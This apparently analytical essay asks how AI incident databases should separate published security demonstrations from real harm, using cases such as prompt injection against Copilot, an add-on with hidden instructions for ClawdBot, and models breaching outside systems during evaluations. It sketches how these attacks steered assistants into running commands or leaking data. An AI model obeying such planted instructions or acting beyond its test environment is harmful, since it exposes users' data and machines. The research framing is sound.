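A test that goes beyond the researcher's own accounts can reach strangers without harming them. ATLAS describes researchers who noticed that chatbots were recommending a software package that didn't exist. They uploaded an empty package under the invented name and recorded more than 30,000 downloads. Those downloads are good evidence that an attacker could have reached many machines, but nobody who installed the package was worse off, because it was empty.

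O'Reilly's second experiment with ClawdBot is a harder case. He published an add-on with hidden instructions that made the assistant run a command that contacted his server. In the first eight hours, 16 users downloaded and ran it. According to MITRE, he used this access only to warn them. Even so, he had caused a command to run on strangers' machines without their agreement, and doing it to demonstrate a weakness does not change that.

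Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a vulnerability becomes an incident when an AI system's unsafe authority leads to actual unauthorised access or control. O'Reilly's test seems to meet that condition. Whether to record it is still a close call, because an incident also needs a consequence beyond ordinary inconvenience, and the 16 people who received a useful warning may have been better off for it. His earlier reading of strangers' passwords is easier to classify as an incident, because the owners' secrets had been disclosed to someone they hadn't chosen to trust.

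In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A test that stays inside its intended environment has no victim, but these organisations had not agreed to take part. This counts as an incident, even though Anthropic had meant to run a test, because there was a specific event, AI systems carried it out, and identifiable parties suffered unauthorised access.

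## What happens to a count that mixes demonstrations with harm

Definitions only help if the labels follow them. The OECD's monitor gathers news stories about AI, and a language model classifies each one as an incident, a hazard or background ("complementary information"). Under the OECD's definitions, a researcher's demonstration on her own account is a hazard, but the monitor often labels such demonstrations as incidents.

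### Similar demonstrations, different labels

In August 2024, researchers published several attacks on AI office assistants. The OECD's monitor labelled the Slack AI flaw a hazard because, according to its page, Slack patched it before any documented damage.

The same month, the researcher Johann Rehberger described a way to steal data through Microsoft's Copilot. He combined prompt injection with "ASCII smuggling", which hides text in characters that the screen doesn't display. Microsoft had patched this flaw too, but the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* labels it an "incident", on the grounds that the attack was "realized". In the summary at the top of the same page, privacy violations are only a possible result of the flaws.

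Michael Bargury of Zenity also attacked Copilot that August, in a talk at the security conference Black Hat. He showed, for example, that an attacker who had taken over an employee's account could get Copilot to write phishing emails in that employee's style. The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* classes the talk as an incident. The monitor also labels each news article separately. Of the 13 articles in this entry, 11 are relevant, and the monitor labelled seven of those as incidents and four as hazards. The other two, labelled complementary information, are unrelated Slovak stories about shoppers who avoid products advertised as using AI.

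The language model reached different conclusions from different articles about the same research. It found no actual harm in *Wired*'s article but "realized harms" in *The Register*'s. The explanation for the whole entry matches the one for Yahoo's article word for word, which suggests that the entry took its label from that article alone. If it had used *Wired*'s, Bargury's talk would have been labeled a hazard.

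Most of the later entries on assistants resemble Rehberger's. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot and xAI Grok AI Incidents* (2026) counts Varonis' Reprompt attack as a realised security incident because researchers had demonstrated it. The explanation in the OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes the flaw as patched by Microsoft "after being exploited", but the summary mentions only Varonis' discovery. Capsule Security found flaws in two tools for building AI agents, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, and the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* describes the flaws as "exploited in practice". In each case, the classifier seems to have misclassified a successful test as a theft.

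The classifier labelled other entries "incident" even while noting that there might be no victim. The OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* reports that nobody had confirmed any exploitation. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) counts Varonis' CoSnitch attack as an incident because a demonstration indicated "realized harm or at least a direct pathway to harm", although a pathway to harm is roughly what the OECD means by a hazard. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Exposes Private GitHub Data* (2025) similarly applies the test of "harm or risk of harm", which almost any serious flaw would pass.

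The label is easier to defend for a Copilot fault in February 2026. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails despite rules that organisations had set up to prevent it. This malfunction happened in customers' own accounts, without a researcher triggering it. But Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch have the same label, so someone who downloaded the monitor's incidents for 2026 and left out its hazards would still count all four.

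These entries show that choosing "incidents only" doesn't reliably remove demonstrations. They concern a few famous products, so they don't give an error rate for the whole monitor. According to the site, its contents should not be treated as the OECD's official views.

### EchoLeak and Incident 1218

Human editors make these decisions at the AI Incident Database, and they have treated Copilot differently. The database holds at least two news articles about EchoLeak, one from BleepingComputer and the other Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025), but neither is attached to an incident. Its page for Microsoft 365 Copilot lists only one incident, which isn't EchoLeak. The editors have therefore probably filed EchoLeak as an issue, as their guide recommends for a demonstration without a victim.

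The one listed incident is Incident 1218, the audit-log flaw that Zack Korman reported in 2025. No attacker is known to have used that flaw either, but the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* lists Copilot's business customers and organisations that rely on audit logs for compliance and security as allegedly harmed.

The entry doesn't give the editor's reasoning, but a likely reason is that log entries went missing in ordinary use, without any attacker. In his article for Pistachio, Korman writes that some companies need these logs to comply with HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, and that courts use them as evidence. A hospital with an incomplete log is already missing records it was supposed to have, whereas EchoLeak would cause a company to lose data only if somebody exploited it.

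The distinction is reasonable but thinly supported. The only evidence for the incident is a report by the person who found the flaw, and he inferred from his own tests that other companies' logs were wrong. The word "allegedly" in the title is therefore necessary.

The OECD's monitor also labels the audit-log flaw an incident, but for a weaker reason. *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) states in its main explanation that no specific harm had occurred, and bases the label on potential harm. Only some of its explanations for individual articles count the missing records as a harm in themselves.

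### A 60% rise with no more harm

Suppose a database lists these invented events over two years.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 60 | 60 |
| Near harms | 10 | 10 |
| Demonstrations | 30 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 160 |

The total rises by 60%, although the number of people and organisations getting hurt may not have changed. The total can also hide an increase in harm. If year three has 90 harms, 10 near harms and 60 demonstrations, the total stays at 160 while harms rise by half.

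Counting only entries labelled "incident" helps if the labels are right. Let *H* be the number of harms, *D* the number of demonstrations, and *q* the share of demonstrations that a classifier wrongly labels as incidents. If the classifier puts near harms under hazards, as the OECD's definitions require, the number of incidents is

*H* + *qD*

If *q* is 0.2, the count rises 18%, from 66 to 78. If *q* is 0.8, it rises 57%, from 84 to 132, which is hardly better than using the raw total. A change in the classifier alone could also produce a trend. If the events of year one happened again exactly, but a new language model raised *q* from 0.2 to 0.8, the count would rise from 66 to 84.

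Totals also give every entry the same weight, so a death counts the same as a flaw that a vendor patched before anyone exploited it. If two people die in one year and nobody dies in the next, but researchers publish three more patched flaws, the total goes up by one. Weighting entries by severity score wouldn't fix this, because a score such as EchoLeak's 9.3 measures what an attack could do, not harm that has already happened. Somebody would have to decide how many patched flaws equal one death, and there is no sensible answer.

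*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both 2024 entries concerned individual suicides. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and three broader accounts, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association. Counting every entry gives a sixfold rise, but counting only individual cases gives a threefold rise.

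The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and broader accounts, they had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Both databases showed an increase, but the nearly tenfold rise in the OECD's entries came mostly from how journalists and the monitor handled a small number of events. A rise from one case to three is too small to establish much of a trend.

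### Why demonstrations multiply

The number of published demonstrations depends on how many people look for flaws, what they gain from finding them, and whether anyone reports the results. All of these can change without any change in what attackers do.

Researchers tend to work on problems that others consider important. Reddy and Gujral note that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked prompt injection as the top threat to language-model applications in its 2025 list. That probably encouraged more people to look for it. Conferences also affect when flaws are disclosed, since one found in February may become public at Black Hat in August.

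Google and OpenAI opened new AI bounty programmes in October 2025 and March 2026, paying researchers to find and report flaws that might otherwise have stayed private. Confidentiality terms can have the opposite effect by keeping some findings out of public databases.

Security companies also use demonstrations to advertise, as PromptArmor and Aim did. Varonis introduces Reprompt as a way to "steal users' darkest secrets", although the secret in its test was a made-up phrase. The marketing pays for work that protects Microsoft's customers, but it gives companies a reason to give each attack a memorable name and to concentrate on famous products, because a similar flaw in an obscure accounting program would be poor advertising.

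A news-based monitor can find only what the press chooses to cover. Fortune (2025) reported on EchoLeak the day Aim published its findings, and the story included a response from Microsoft. A company that has lost customer data is unlikely to be as forthcoming with reporters.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a six-stage funnel into a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record that survives, and pass it to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fall within its scope. As an example with invented figures, if a real theft has a 70% chance of getting through each stage and a demonstration by a company that wants publicity has a 95% chance, about 12 of every 100 thefts would enter the database (0.7⁶), compared with about 74 of every 100 demonstrations (0.95⁶).

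Mengesha and colleagues also expect databases to capture sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims who complain publicly. The databases are much more likely to miss a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English. A total that mixes demonstrations with harms therefore over-represents demonstrations and misses many less newsworthy harms.

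### What one entry stands for

In the AI Incident Database, a *report* is a source document, usually a news article, and one incident can have many reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from March 2026 of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident. Quoting the number of reports as the number of incidents would therefore overstate incidents by a factor of about four.

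The database's rules prevent some double counting. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attach a later lawsuit or regulator's notice to the original incident rather than create a new one. They also allow editors to record a coordinated campaign as a single incident, even if it had many victims. Their October 2026 guide adds that a campaign and an event within it can each have an entry if both are useful. Separate entries make the events easier to find, but the total is harder to interpret because a victim may appear twice.

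The OECD's monitor groups articles automatically, using a rolling window of four days. If a newspaper reports a theft on Monday and publishes an analysis the following week, the monitor may treat them as separate events. It can also combine unrelated events. The Reprompt entry covers a test with a made-up secret, but it also includes the sexualised images of women and minors that Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated without their consent. No single label would be right for both the test and the serious harm to real people.

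Flaws are no easier to count consistently. Varonis' three Copilot attacks all began with a prompt in a link, and the monitor has an entry for each. They could count as three flaws, because Microsoft had to make separate repairs, or as three uses of one technique. The theft of emails through the fake Postmark connector could count as a single incident even if it affected hundreds of companies. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the relative amount of harm from three entries for Copilot and one for Postmark.

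### The totals people quote

When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper in 2026, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents. The OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, for a total of 14,530. A speaker could therefore cite about 1,500 recorded events or nearly ten times as many, depending on the source, and the difference would be very weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

Hazards make up 37% of the OECD's combined total. Removing them leaves 9,218 entries labelled as incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitor's filters also let in accounts of potential vulnerabilities and stories about general patterns. Their totals don't list demonstrations separately, so it isn't clear how many of the 9,218 are cases like Rehberger's.

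The AI Incident Database is more selective, but its total depends heavily on volunteers. By the time of the paper it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. If a few of the busiest lost interest or started using automatic news alerts, the annual count could change noticeably without any change in the number of harms.

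Researchers who work from these databases can introduce further uncertainty. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another public collection. They left out the OECD's monitor because it was automatically curated and used a broader definition of an incident. But when they couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers assumed this was the wrong decision for the dog because they didn't know either way.

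That method works well enough for mapping the kinds of harm AI might cause, which was much of the study's purpose, but it would be a bad way to count victims. At worst, it would count Dana's test as the theft of a real password. Li and colleagues warn that their dataset probably doesn't represent the true scope or frequency of harm, but people can easily omit that warning when they quote "499 incidents".

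Krawczyk and colleagues cite two totals as evidence of the "significant scale" of attacks on AI: 500 attacks from a dataset that uses MITRE's ATLAS, and 89 "real-world" attack scenarios from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. ATLAS contains researchers' exercises as well as incidents, so neither total can be taken as a count of crimes without checking the cases. Krawczyk and colleagues say both totals are too low because many attacks go unreported. They may well be right, but the totals may still count exercises as attacks.

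### Can an inflated count still be too low?

Mengesha and colleagues make a better version of that argument. They write that because so much AI harm goes unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. A database that wrongly includes a few demonstrations but misses hundreds of real cases still undercounts the harm.

A count that includes demonstrations does not overstate harm if at least as many harms are missing from it as demonstrations are included. Suppose 600 people suffered a certain kind of harm and a database recorded 60 of them, along with 90 demonstrations. Its count of 150 would still be far below the true figure. But if only five thefts had occurred, and the database recorded two of them along with 10 demonstrations, its count of 12 would be more than double the true figure.

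Self-harm involving chatbots is probably closer to the first case. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 2.4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 2025, in which a chatbot responded badly to someone seeking support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts. These figures are rough. They are based on OpenAI's published figures and estimates of how many people use chatbots, and they assume other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. A bad response also doesn't necessarily lead to an injury. Still, wrongly counting three safety tests as harm would make no difference on that scale.

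Data theft through office assistants could be closer to the second case. Researchers have published many demonstrations, but confirmed thefts through hidden instructions are hard to find. There may be hundreds of undetected thefts or almost none, so nobody can be confident that there have been at least as many thefts as demonstrations.

A lower bound is also not reliable evidence of a trend. In the invented example, the totals of 100 and 160 might both be below the true number of harms, but the 60% rise would still be false. Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons over time are more robust than absolute figures when biases remain stable, but a surge in demonstrations makes the bias unstable.

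Even a correct count of harms doesn't show whether a product has become more dangerous, because more people may be using it. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of conversations in which Americans sought support over self-harm or suicidal thoughts tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. So although the number of bad responses rose, the share of conversations with bad responses fell from 60% to about a third. They couldn't make a similar estimate for cyberattacks, partly because attackers don't announce what they are doing and failed attempts go unreported.

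The strongest reason to keep demonstrations in a public record is early warning. Bargury disclosed the audit-log flaw about a year before Korman noticed it by accident. If customers had heard about it when Bargury disclosed it, they could have kept other records of who opened sensitive files. A database limited to proven harm would not have listed the flaw until it was too late to recover the missing entries.

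Demonstrations are better used as evidence in an estimate of risk than as stand-ins for thefts that nobody detects. Using them as stand-ins has some appeal for hosted assistants, where the vendor holds most of the evidence. But nobody knows how many undetected thefts one demonstration corresponds to. It might be fifty or none, and the number could change from one year to the next.

### From a demonstration to an expected loss

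An estimate of risk multiplies the chance of exploitation by the loss if it happens. For a company considering one kind of attack over a year, the expected loss is roughly

*w* × *t* × *L*

where *w* is the chance that the attack would work on its assistant, *t* is the chance that an attacker would try it that year if it worked, and *L* is the loss from a successful attack. The chance of exploitation is *w* × *t*.

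Suppose Maria's employer thinks there is a 20% chance that a hidden email could make its assistant leak data. It puts the chance of an attempt at 5% and the loss at $200,000, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $2,000. Dana then demonstrates the attack on the same product. The company now knows the attack works, so *w* rises from 0.2 to about 1 and the expected loss rises to about $10,000. These numbers are invented, and a real estimate would also allow for attacks that work only some of the time.

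Suppose another security company demonstrates the same flaw a week later. A mixed count goes up by one, but the estimate barely changes because *w* is already about 1. Ten more would do little except confirm that Dana hadn't made a mistake. The second report would matter if it showed something new, such as a way to steal files as well as emails, because that could increase *L*.

Evidence of a real attack would affect a different part of the estimate. If criminals had started using the flaw against similar companies, Maria's employer might raise *t* from 5% to 30%, which would bring the expected loss to $60,000. Dana's demonstration gave her employer little reason to raise *t*. Publishing the method may raise *t* somewhat, since attackers can copy it, but that effect is separate from showing that the method works.

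The vendor then fixes the flaw, which closes Dana's route. But her finding has shown that the product was weaker than the company thought, so the company might now put the chance that some similar route works at 50%, for an expected loss of $5,000. That is half the figure before the fix but still more than the company's original estimate. A patched flaw can therefore be a good reason to worry more about a product, even though it shouldn't be counted as a harm.

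### Reporting the numbers separately

The simplest fix is to publish the numbers in separate rows and leave out the total. The invented database might report its two years this way.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Harms (events) | 60 | 60 |
| Confirmed | 45 | 44 |
| Alleged or unclear | 15 | 16 |
| Deaths | 2 | 1 |
| People and organisations known to be harmed | 5,200 | 3,900 |
| Near harms (events) | 10 | 10 |
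| Demonstrations (published reports) | 30 | 90 |
| Distinct flaws demonstrated | 22 | 41 |
| Flaws still open at the end of the year | 6 | 9 |

The separate rows show that harm events held steady, fewer victims were identified, and researchers published three times as many demonstrations. The number of distinct flaws rose less, from 22 to 41, because several teams reported the same ones. Someone deciding whether to buy an office assistant might care most about the flaws still open, while someone writing about injuries could ignore the bottom three rows.

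An editor could sort most entries by asking whether anything happened, or nearly happened, to someone who hadn't agreed to the test. Bargury's talk and Reprompt would go under demonstrations, and Copilot's unauthorised email summaries under harms. The Grok images would need their own entry. The table has a row for alleged or unclear harm because some cases, including the audit-log flaw, would remain difficult to sort.

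The OECD's monitor handles too many stories for people to read them all, but people could check a random sample. If they read 100 entries labelled "incident" and found that 15 were demonstrations, the true share among all entries with that label would probably be between about 9% and 23%. Publishing that range beside the total would let readers judge how much mislabelling could affect the count. The monitor would need a new check whenever it changed its language model, and would have to reclassify earlier years with the new model before comparing them with later ones.

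Some thefts will be discovered years after they happen. The publisher should add each one to the year it happened and link it to any earlier demonstration of the same flaw, without moving or deleting the demonstration. Figures for past years will therefore change, so each edition needs a date. Atherton and McGregor already ask editors who audit the AI Incident Database using a downloaded copy to record the download date.
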